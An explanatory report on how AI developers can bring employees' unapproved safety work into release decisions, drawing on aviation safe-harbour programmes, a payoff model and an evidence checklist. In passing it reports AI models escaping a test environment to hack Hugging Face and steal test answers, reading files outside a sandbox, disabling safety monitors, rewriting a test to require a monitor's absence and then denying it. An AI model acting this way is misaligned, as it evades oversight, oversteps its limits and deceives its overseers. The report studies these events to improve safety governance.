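# Bringing covert safety work inside AI developers into release decisions

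## What covert safety work is and how AI release decisions are made

Covert safety work is work that an AI company's employees do for safety reasons and that management has not approved or does not know about. A typical case is an engineer testing a model for a danger that nobody asked about. Such work matters mostly because it can affect release decisions, which are decisions to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the company's own staff. A company's release governance consists of the rules, people and evidence by which it makes those decisions.

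Large AI developers test their models before release and publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks rely mainly on evidence that the company itself ordered. An employee who gathered evidence without asking anyone has no established way to get it to the people who decide on a release, and nobody has published a complete procedure for doing so. Some parts of such a procedure are current practice at AI companies, others come from older industries, and many are still only proposals.

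### Four kinds of covert work

Safety work can be covert without being completely secret. Close colleagues often know about it, and a manager may half know without ever having agreed to it. But a researcher whose job includes choosing what to test isn't working covertly when they choose a safety test. There is no settled classification, but four kinds of work are worth distinguishing because they put different things at risk.

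- Unrequested findings. An employee runs an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do) that nobody assigned, or notices something odd in ordinary use and follows it up. The model and the product stay as they were. The finding may be mistaken, or it may be right and never leave one person's notes.
- Unrequested safeguards in shared systems. An employee adds a monitor, a filter or a permission check to code that other teams rely on. Even a good safeguard can break a colleague's work, and the colleague will not know where to look for the fault.
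- Undisclosed changes to a model or product. An employee alters training data, settings or standing instructions so that the model behaves more safely, and tells nobody. This is the hardest kind to defend. Those who decide on release then judge a model that differs from the one in their documents, and earlier test results may no longer apply to it.
- Contact with outsiders through unapproved channels. An employee talks to an outside researcher, a journalist or an official without permission. The conversation may expose confidential information, and whether the law protects the employee depends on who was told what.

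One project can involve several of these. For example, an engineer might find a fault in a private test, add a filter to catch it, and ask a friend at a university whether the filter makes sense. The company then has a finding it has not checked, shared code it does not know about, and possibly a leak.

### How a model reaches release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it already uses a staged process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. During research, staff train and test a model inside sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments that limit what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Early on, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment (how reliably it does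 what its developers intend), the company relies on sandboxing and monitoring. Later it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

The sign-off runs roughly as follows.

1. Staff evaluate the model and compare the results with thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must not go out until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model.
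2. Staff write up what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, in two separate reports.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads both. It assesses the risk that remains and, as the company explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.
4. The leadership decides. A Safety and Security Committee of the board has oversight.

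The advisory group makes a recommendation, and executives sign off on the decision. An unrequested finding is therefore most useful at the second step, before the reports are complete. After that, acting on new evidence means reopening a recommendation that senior people have already made.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists a broad range of sources for its risk assessments: evaluations, outside research, monitoring after release, investigations of serious incidents, and consultation with internal and external experts. Findings from an employee's own test could enter as expert consultation, but consultation describes people whom the company approaches, and this employee would be coming forward unasked.

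Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leaves somewhat more room for informal evidence. Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. The alignment assessment in one of Anthropic's cards included informal reports from staff who had tried the model in a pilot, alongside the results of monitoring its internal use. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that monitoring of internal deployment had caught rare cases of the model working around protections. Informal observation therefore already reaches at least one company's release documents, but it comes from a pilot that the company set up, and such evidence is much easier to accept than the results of a test that somebody ran secretly.

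Internal deployment deserves as much attention as public release, because a model can do damage even when only staff can use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had, against instructions, posted its benchmark results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company withdrew the model from staff, improved the safeguards and then put it back into internal use. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, and the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. Withdrawing a model from staff is also a decision about who can use it, and outsiders would have had no way to see this one without the disclosure.

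### The Hugging Face incident

A day after that disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported a much worse incident. Its staff had been running an internal evaluation of how well models could find and exploit security weaknesses. They had deliberately left off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this, to measure the models' maximum ability. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they obtained solutions to the test they were taking.

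Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It made the attack public on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and published a technical timeline on 27 July. A day later OpenAI said that the prototype was a research model it had never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI's final report of 26 August also listed as affected a customer of the technology company Modal Labs and an account on another, unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI staff had received an alert in June. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, took part in a review of the models' behaviour, and that California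 later cited the incident in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

No public release of the prototype was pending when this happened. Under the three-stage scheme OpenAI published in November, the model was still in research. A worried employee would have needed to reach whoever decided to run the evaluation and chose its protections, long before the formal review that precedes a launch. OpenAI has since moved some protections to that earlier point. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

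### Why people keep such work to themselves

Direct evidence on covert work at AI developers is scarce because the work is hidden. The closest systematic research is on industrial laboratories, where management scholars have long known about "bootleg" research. Criscuolo and ter Wal give the familiar example of the Post-it note. An employee discovered the wrong kind of glue in 1968, and after the project ended, kept working on it in secret for six years until a use for it emerged.

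*Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) studies bootlegging inside a large multinational, which it calls Neptune. It defines bootlegging as work that employees begin on their own initiative, without formal support and often out of senior managers' sight, to benefit the company. The definition excludes schemes such as 3M's rule that staff may spend 15% of their time on their own projects, because the company has given permission in advance. Covert safety work fits this definition closely, apart from the purpose.

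They interviewed 25 senior technical staff and 10 research managers, then surveyed all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the technical career ladder. Of the 408 who answered, 238 gave complete enough responses to analyse. Respondents reported how much of their week they spent on unofficial projects, then and three years earlier, and which innovation rating their managers had given them. About a quarter held the top rating. Those who had spent more time on unofficial work were more likely to hold it, and an increase from 14% to 23% of the week was associated with a 17% higher probability. Earlier unofficial work predicted later ratings, but earlier ratings did not predict later unofficial work, which is evidence against the idea that star employees simply get away with more of it.

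Interviewed staff kept new ideas secret until they had data because they expected managers to reject an idea in its early, unconvincing state. One engineer said that having data "changes the whole power balance" with a senior manager. Another avoided raising new work with management before being convinced of its worth because "otherwise, all you get is pain."

An AI safety researcher with a half-finished evaluation has the same reason to wait. But waiting does more harm in safety work, because a finding about a model loses most of its use once the model is released, whereas a glue can mature for six years. The rewards differ too. Neptune's managers rated people on the value they created for the business, and a successful bootlegged product makes everyone look good, while a successful safety finding may delay a launch.

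The benefit of bootlegging appeared only in units where the practice was common, and it disappeared in units with a weak record of innovation. Partway through the study, Neptune tightened its control of early-stage projects, and staff who increased their unofficial work during that period were less likely to get the top rating. AI developers are now adding formal reviews of their own, so employees who respond by hiding more work might also fare badly. This is an extrapolation from one company without a control group, and from people who had worked there for almost twenty years on average and were recalling their own habits.

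Lack of resources is another part of the explanation for covert work, but a bigger safety budget would probably not end it. A standard account holds that employees start unofficial projects when an organisation sets ambitious goals and then does not fund them. A company that declares safety a priority but assigns few people to it would fit this account well. However, *The nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) describes unofficial projects that do not fit this pattern.

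### Ethics staff as individual advocates

An official mandate helps less than one might expect. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in the field. Companies had hired these team members to raise problems, and most colleagues received them kindly, but they had little authority to require anything. They therefore worked as what the researchers call ethics entrepreneurs, getting changes made through personal contacts, persuasion and tact.

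Product launches were the main obstacle. Managers set dates, ethics review tended to come late, and a recommendation that threatened the date was usually rejected. A former engineer, "Morgan" (all the names are pseudonyms), said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if that meant standing in the way of a launch. Companies also rewarded staff for metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and harm that has not happened yet is difficult to count. One intern had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

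Some disguised the work a little. "Kate" rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help make a better product. Others felt exposed. "Dave" left a company after realising that, if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, without any protection.

It is uncertain how far this applies to teams that work on catastrophic risk at AI developers. The interviews are a few years old, the interviewees worked mostly on fairness and related harms, and the researchers had to contact more than 150 people to get 25, with many refusing because of non-disclosure agreements. People in the worst positions may well be missing from the sample. The broad finding does recur in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners in many countries, which found that respondents often lacked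 the support they needed to deal with ethical problems they had noticed.

### Ten people in an indifferent company

The most discussed scenario of what a few such people could achieve at an AI developer comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) imagines a company in a great hurry whose leaders talk about AI risk now and then but do not take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously. The company is loosely run, so they are fairly free to build what they like, but they have little political capital and keep their jobs as long as firing them is more trouble than leaving them alone.

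The ten people could gather concrete evidence of risk, do alignment research or put safety measures in place. Shlegeris focuses on the measures and argues that the group's weak position imposes two conditions on them. A measure must use little computing power, because the group has little. It must also require almost nothing of colleagues, who will have it removed as soon as it gets in their way. Techniques can be complicated if only the team has to deal with the complexity. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the risk, and wants researchers to develop techniques that need little computing power now so that such people can use them later. The company in this proposal is hypothetical. The ten do not exactly hide their work, which the company tolerates without ever having approved it. This is probably the more common form of covert work.

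Safety researchers disputed the compute budget in the replies. Shlegeris had sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's compute, the processing power on which AI research runs. One commenter, who had earlier argued for 3%, calculated that ten people among roughly a thousand researchers would get 1% by headcount. They might get more because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use the models, make sense for other reasons too. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, put the share at perhaps 0.3%, reasoning that safety staff are not a compute-heavy team and that a company like this one would consider their work less useful than its other research. Another commenter doubted that an irresponsible company would give 3% to a subject it did not care about, and thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former "superalignment" team before taking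 it back.

Shah did not think the number mattered much, since useful safety work is possible on 0.3%. That seems right for research but is less clear for safeguards that run all the time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that when OpenAI stepped up its monitoring after the incident, with its leadership's full backing, the added compute overhead was about 20%. That 20% may not be a share of the whole company's compute, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that ten people on a tolerated budget could watch only a sample of what the models do.

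Shah mainly objected to the other condition, that the work leave everyone else's unchanged. Shah wrote that "approximately zero useful things" meet it and that Shlegeris was underestimating how complex production systems are. A second commenter agreed, saying that most systems only just work and nobody wants to risk breaking one without a benefit in return. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most and that the scenario mainly concerned models in internal use, but granted that some of the ten would need unusual hustle and political skill.

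For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in such roles about the responsible use of generative AI. Without backing from leaders, respondents could still review their own or their team's work and follow data privacy standards. They needed leaders' support for audits, adversarial testing and product delays, the practices that would affect a release most. Where leaders were committed, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely.

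The two sides came closest to agreeing on after-the-fact monitoring, in which a team reads records of what models did inside the company without interrupting anyone. Shah thought this would still make some work harder but called the problem surmountable, especially if the same analysis gave the company information it wanted. The ten would also depend on others. Shah counted having to "bug other people" for information among the ordinary burdens of any organisation of more than a thousand people, and a team that asks for another team's logs will eventually have to explain why it wants them.

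## Bringing a hidden project into the open

Anyone doing covert safety work eventually has to decide whether to tell the company. The closest thing to a tested model for disclosure comes from aviation, which has run two voluntary reporting programmes for decades.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company writes an evaluation that nobody assigned and runs it on a model close to release. In 3 of 500 coding tasks, the model switches off a safety alert. Nobody else knows about the test. The engineer can report the result now, run more tests first, or say nothing.

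### Reasons to stay quiet

Management may cancel the work or punish its author. In the replies to *Ten people on the inside*, one commenter warned that a very irresponsible developer might stop its staff from publishing evidence of risk, or try to prevent such research, because the results could hurt its interests. Another commenter thought it plausible that a company would conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause constant problems, and would avoid hiring them.

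Disclosure also uses up political capital. If the engineer reports the three failures and they turn out to come from a bug in the test, managers will listen less carefully next time. The technical staff at Neptune reasoned similarly when they kept new ideas to themselves until they had data.

### Reasons to disclose

People deciding on a release cannot use evidence they have never seen. Aviation once had a similar problem. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed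 for telling pilots at other airlines. The warning didn't reach the people who needed it even though nobody had hidden it, and a finding kept in one engineer's private notes is even less likely to reach the people deciding on a release.

Undisclosed changes are also a security risk. When a company finds an unexplained edit in its code or in a model's instructions, it can't quickly tell a colleague's safeguard from an intruder's back door, so it has to investigate. If a well-meaning engineer can get a change into a product without review, a malicious one can too. Someone working alone is also more likely to miss their own mistakes.

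The case for secrecy depends on the kind of work. Silence is most defensible for an unrequested finding, and only while the test is unfinished and no decision depends on it. An engineer can reasonably prototype a safeguard for a shared system in private, but should tell the system's owners before installing it. An engineer who hides a filter because colleagues would remove it expects them to refuse if asked, and needs to persuade them or take the matter to someone more senior.

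An employee has no good reason to hide a change to a model or product from the company. Whether to disclose contact with outsiders depends on what was shared and with whom. An employee can discuss published methods with a friend at a university without exposing anything, but the company needs to know about a leak of unpublished results so it can limit the damage. The law protects some reports to officials, and an employee who has made one should get legal advice before telling the company.

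### The two unauthorised changes to Grok

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show that good intentions help little once a change is live. Both involved changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. Neither change was safety work, but an employee could secretly add a safety instruction to a prompt in the same way.

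In February 2025, users of X noticed a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. eWeek reported that the employee had seen negative posts on X and that xAI's code reviewers had missed the change.

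If this account is right, a new employee who was trying to help made a chatbot that Musk calls "maximally truth-seeking" hide criticism of him. The account comes from xAI, though, and blaming one new employee was convenient for the company.

The second change went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. This time the problem was more than an oversight by reviewers. xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The effect on users was the same whether or not the staff involved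 had also meant well, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to them.

xAI then promised new controls, which CNBC listed. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying a prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

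The first of these controls soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, xAI blamed part of Grok's instructions for antisemitic messages Grok had posted. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI quoted was missing from the published history of its prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so Willison recommended in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that each prompt be published automatically when it went live.

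Most companies offer outsiders even less to check. By November 2025, xAI was regularly releasing its full prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), and Anthropic was publishing those for Claude's website and mobile apps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems. Users of those companies' products could not have caught a line like the one from February, so staff would have had to find it.

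### A sorting procedure

Someone with a hidden project can classify it by asking the questions below in order and stopping at the first "yes". This proposed procedure relies on code review and access controls, which are ordinary practice at software companies, although xAI's experience shows that both can fail.

1. Has the work changed something that colleagues or users rely on, without the owner's knowledge, or sent confidential material outside the company through a channel that neither the company nor the law allows? If so, it must stop at once. The author makes no further changes and tells the system's owner and the security team the same day. The owner then decides how to undo the change. An author who quietly removes a hidden filter has made a second undisclosed change, and may expose users to whatever the filter was blocking.
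2. Could the work affect a pending decision to give anyone access to a model, including the company's own staff? If so, the author must disclose it before that decision, and preferably before staff finish the written reports on which it rests. The author doesn't need to be certain. It is enough that the people signing off would want to know about the finding if it were true.
3. Is it neither of these? Then it may stay informal. Examples are a half-built test, a prototype filter that runs only on the author's own machine, or an experiment on an old model that nobody plans to use. The author should keep dated notes and ask the questions again whenever the work grows or somebody sets a release date.

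In the invented example, the answer to the first question is no because the engineer has changed nothing. The answer to the second is yes because the model is close to release, so the engineer has to disclose the 3 failures in 500 before the release decision. Waiting for a larger sample is reasonable only if it will be ready in time. If the engineer had also put a filter into the shared code to catch these failures, they would have to turn it off at once and still disclose the finding.

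The procedure is weak because authors classify their own work and will be tempted to call it informal. One remedy is to let people describe a case anonymously and ask which category it belongs to. Another is to require disclosure in doubtful cases. Neither will help much unless people can disclose their work safely.

### How aviation protects people who report

A safe harbour is a promise that someone who discloses a matter in a set way will not be punished for it. American aviation has two kinds, and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), takes part in both.

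The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) came out of the TWA crash and began work in April 1976. The FAA funds it but asked NASA to run it because NASA does not enforce aviation rules. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the process. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the person's name and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts then remove any other identifying details. If the FAA learns of a reported violation in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if certain conditions are met.

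An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) operates inside an airline or other aviation company. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee made up of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews each report. They decide by consensus, meaning that each can accept the result even if they would have preferred another. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides. The committee may require training or other corrective action, which stays out of the employee's personnel file. It can also recommend changes to the company's procedures. The company may refuse, but the programme's manager must record why.

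The table sets out the conditions of both programmes and a possible version for an AI developer. The last column is a proposal.

| | ASRS | ASAP | AI developer (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the disclosure | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | A manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector | One person from security, one from safety and one chosen by staff, none of them responsible for the launch date |
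| Time limit | 10 days after the violation, or after the person knew or should have known of it | At the committee's discretion; no limit where the FAA has no other evidence of the event | The same day for a live change; for a finding, ten working days or the next release decision, whichever is sooner |
| Forgiven | Inadvertent violations, if the FAA has found no other violation by that person in five years | Violations that were neither intentional nor reckless | Working without permission; modest use of company computing power; a first undisclosed change, if the author reports it before anyone finds it |
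| Not forgiven | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence | Intentional or reckless conduct, crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification | Falsified results; bypassing review or security controls; carrying on after an order to stop |

The aviation rules are hard to borrow mainly because both programmes are meant for slips and exclude deliberate violations, while covert safety work is nearly always deliberate. An AI company that copied the rules would leave most of that work unprotected. The ASAP rules have one narrow exception, under which the committee may accept a report from a pilot who broke a flight rule only as far as an emergency required. An AI developer would need a much wider exception, covering people who knowingly worked without permission but bypassed no control. Aviation offers no evidence on whether such an exception would work.

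Under the proposed rules, the employee who changed Grok in February could have claimed protection by admitting it before users noticed. The rules would not have protected whoever bypassed the review process in May, but a company would still be wise to punish someone who came forward much less than someone it caught. Otherwise, the person who made such a change has a strong reason to leave it in place.

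Anonymity will also protect people less at an AI company than it does in aviation. NASA receives reports from pilots and mechanics across a whole country, but if only a handful of people can test an unreleased model, a report's findings may reveal who wrote it. Employees would depend mostly on the company's promise to protect them. The company should make that promise in writing before anyone needs it. When it introduces the scheme, it could also give people a month to disclose older projects that have missed the deadline.

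The hypothetical engineer would send the three recipients the records of all 500 tasks and get back a dated receipt, an idea taken from the ASRS strip. The recipients would pass the finding, without the engineer's name, to the staff preparing the release reports. Before the release decision, the engineer would get a written answer saying what the company had done or why it had done nothing. This step borrows from the ASAP rule on recording refusals.

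### What the aviation programmes have achieved

People do use these programmes. According to NASA, ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports in fifty years and sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA also credits the system with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. But NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

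ASAP figures give a better idea of how much would otherwise stay hidden. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs the programme for charter and business aircraft operators, received 760 reports between January and June 2026. In 703 of them, about 92%, the report was the only source of information about the event. This does not prove that the promise of protection caused people to report, since some might have done so anyway. The *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) also cautions that the data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet quantify how much the risk has changed.

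### A simple model of the choice

Some arithmetic helps to show which features of a safe harbour matter most. Suppose that an employee compares the expected payoff of silence with that of disclosure:

- Silence pays (1 − d)s − dC.
- Disclosure pays pv − rC.

Here d is the chance that someone discovers the hidden work, s is what the work is worth to the employee if it continues in secret, and C is the harm punishment does to the employee. After a disclosure, p is the chance that the company acts on it, v is what that action is worth to the employee, and r is the chance that the company punishes the employee anyway. The units are arbitrary and the numbers below are illustrative.

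With d = 0.2, s = 3, C = 10, p = 0.3, v = 6 and r = 0.3, silence has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4. Disclosure has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.2, so the employee keeps quiet. If a safe harbour cuts the risk of punishment, r, from 0.3 to 0.05, the value of disclosure rises to 1.3 and it becomes the better choice. If the company instead doubles the chance of acting, p, to 0.6, the value of disclosure rises to 0.6, which is only narrowly better than silence. With the other values unchanged, r has to fall below 0.14, or p has to rise above about 0.57, for disclosure to be better than silence.

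A company might prefer to search harder for hidden work, which raises d. This makes silence less attractive but disclosure no safer. Once d passes about 0.23, silence leaves the employee worse off than never running the test, and with r still at 0.3, so does disclosure. In the invented example, the company would have caught no rule-breaker and would not know that its model sometimes switches off a safety alert.

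The model's biggest omission is that it counts only the employee's own payoffs, so harm to the public from a bad release matters only as far as the employee cares about it. It also assigns the same C to being caught as to coming forward, though being caught is probably worse for the employee, which would favour disclosure. It treats p and r as separate, but a finding serious enough to delay a launch may be more likely both to get a response and to make enemies. Finally, it covers a single choice by one person, but colleagues watch what happens to the first person who speaks up and revise their own estimates of r.

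In practice, employees respond to the risk they perceive, whatever the policy promises. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 ethics workshops with engineering teams at Google. It cites earlier research showing that people raise concerns only when they are confident it will not damage their standing.

### Signs that a safe harbour is failing

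A fall in disclosures could mean that people are hiding less or that they trust the scheme less. When the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw a decline during 2025, it suggested seasonal effects and better compliance as possible causes, but warned that employees might simply be taking part less. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported that the last explanation could be more likely, since ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. An AI developer can make a similar comparison by counting the covert projects it discovers through code audits or by accident. If it keeps finding undisclosed projects, people do not trust the scheme.

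Disputes over discipline can shut down a reporting programme. Pilots at Delta Air Lines stopped taking part in their Aviation Safety Action Program in 2006, and it took more than two years to come back. Programmes at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. In each case, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the airline and the pilots' union disagreed about whether the airline had treated people who filed reports fairly.

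An audit of that period, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), identified two sources of the trouble. Many pilots saw any corrective action, even extra simulator training, as punishment. The two sides also disagreed about whether an airline could discipline a pilot using information it had obtained separately from the report. An AI company should expect the same argument if someone discloses a project and then loses computing time or a promotion for supposedly unrelated reasons. It can check for this by tracking people's careers for a year or two after they disclose.

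A safe harbour can also be too generous. The same audit began with the death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006, who was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for protection under their airline's ASAP, and the review committee accepted the case. The FAA's inspector on the committee had once flown for the airline, and later gave the airline confidential information about a complaint over the decision. The auditors found that some committees regarded the programme as an amnesty under which any corrective action would be wrong. At an AI developer, similar warning signs would be that whoever receives the disclosure has a stake in the launch, or that someone is protected even though their hidden change has already done serious harm.

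Repeated reports of the same problem suggest that people still trust the scheme but the company does not act on the reports. The auditors saw airlines report the same altitude errors and proposed remedies quarter after quarter. If staff disclose the same weakness in one model after another, the company should compare its written answers with the changes it made.

Even a scheme that people trust can fail if disclosures are handled slowly. In the El Paso case, the airline and the union saw the pilots' report immediately, but the FAA's inspector first saw it at the committee's meeting, seven days after the accident. An AI developer can record the day each disclosure arrived and the day the people signing off on the release first read it. If they often read disclosures only after deciding, the safe harbour is protecting employees but not informing release decisions.

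## Turning informal findings into evidence for a release decision

A disclosure can arrive in time and still be too vague to use. If the engineer in the invented example writes only that the model "sometimes turns off safety alerts", the people deciding on release can't tell whether this reflects a bug in a homemade test or a problem serious enough to postpone the launch. The engineer has to turn the note into evidence, ideally with a colleague whose job is testing models.

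No AI developer has published a standard form for reporting an employee's own finding. The six-part checklist below is a proposal, based mostly on details that developers already include when they describe incidents in system cards. The statistical methods are standard, and the steps for adopting a safeguard are based on ordinary software engineering.

### The evidence checklist

| What the decision-makers need | What the engineer would write (invented example) |
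|---|---|
| The claim | During some coding tasks, the model switches off a safety alert that nobody asked it to touch. |
| The method | 500 coding tasks, one run each, with the exact instructions, the reason for choosing these tasks, the rule for counting a failure, and records of every run. |
| The model version | The snapshot's internal name, the test dates, and the safeguards and standing instructions in force. |
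| The size of the effect | 3 failures in 500 runs, or 0.6%, with a 95% interval of 0.12% to 1.74%. |
| Other explanations | A faulty alert, ambiguous instructions, a scoring mistake, or a model that recognised the test. |
| The decision requested | 5,000 fresh runs by another team before sign-off. If the rate is 0.4% or higher, no release without a tested safeguard. |

Developers save many versions of a model, called snapshots, during training, so whether a result applies depends on which one was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a good example of the detail needed. An outside partner had put the model in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic states that the partner was testing the final snapshot and a near-final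 one, and that it then found the same behaviour in earlier runs of Fable 5. Opus 5 cannot be compared because the partner ran it only after fixing the weakness.

Ruling out other explanations takes the most work. Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 closely resemble the invented example. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. It had instructions not to post in Slack, the workplace chat app, and eventually applied them to automatic safety alerts as well. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying code from another project and removed the monitor from its user's program. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that Astra also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring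 with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said no.

OpenAI does not yet know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it. The first problem might need only clearer instructions, while the second would be a much stronger reason to hold a model back. To find out, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations (two tasks that differ in one respect), rerun agents from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity.

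The engineer could do the first two with little effort. They could restart each of the three failed runs 100 times from just before the model touched the alert. They could then replace the safety alert with an equally noisy notification unrelated to safety. If the model switches off both equally often, it is probably clearing away noise. The finding is more serious if the model switches off the safety alert more often.

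A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The problem may be worse for homemade tests, which are often crude. One remedy is to take tasks from real work. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is a much better basis for comparison than 500 invented tasks, but Astra still received flags, and it removed the monitor in October.

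The request for a decision is the easiest part to leave out. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar notes that, by OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw the models in the Hugging Face incident communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated the significance of what the team had seen. A specific request forces the reader to agree, refuse or propose something else.

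### What three failures in 500 can show

Three failures in 500 runs is a rate of 0.6%, but the true rate could be quite different. The usual "exact" 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 1.74%. If the true rate were 0.12%, a model would produce three or more failures in 500 runs only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.74%, the model would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

Suppose users give the model 200,000 coding tasks a day. The best estimate is 1,200 failures a day, but the data fit anything from about 250 to 3,500. If the three failures turn out to be real, even 250 a day is hard to dismiss. A decision-maker who hears only "0.6%" will probably overestimate how much the engineer knows, and one who hears only "three failures" will probably underestimate the problem.

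| Result | Plausible true rate | Failures a day at 200,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 500 | 0.12% to 1.74% | 250 to 3,500 |
| 30 in 5,000 | about 0.4% to 0.9% | 800 to 1,700 |
| 0 in 500 | up to 0.6% | up to 1,200 |
| 0 in 5,000 | up to 0.06% | up to 120 |

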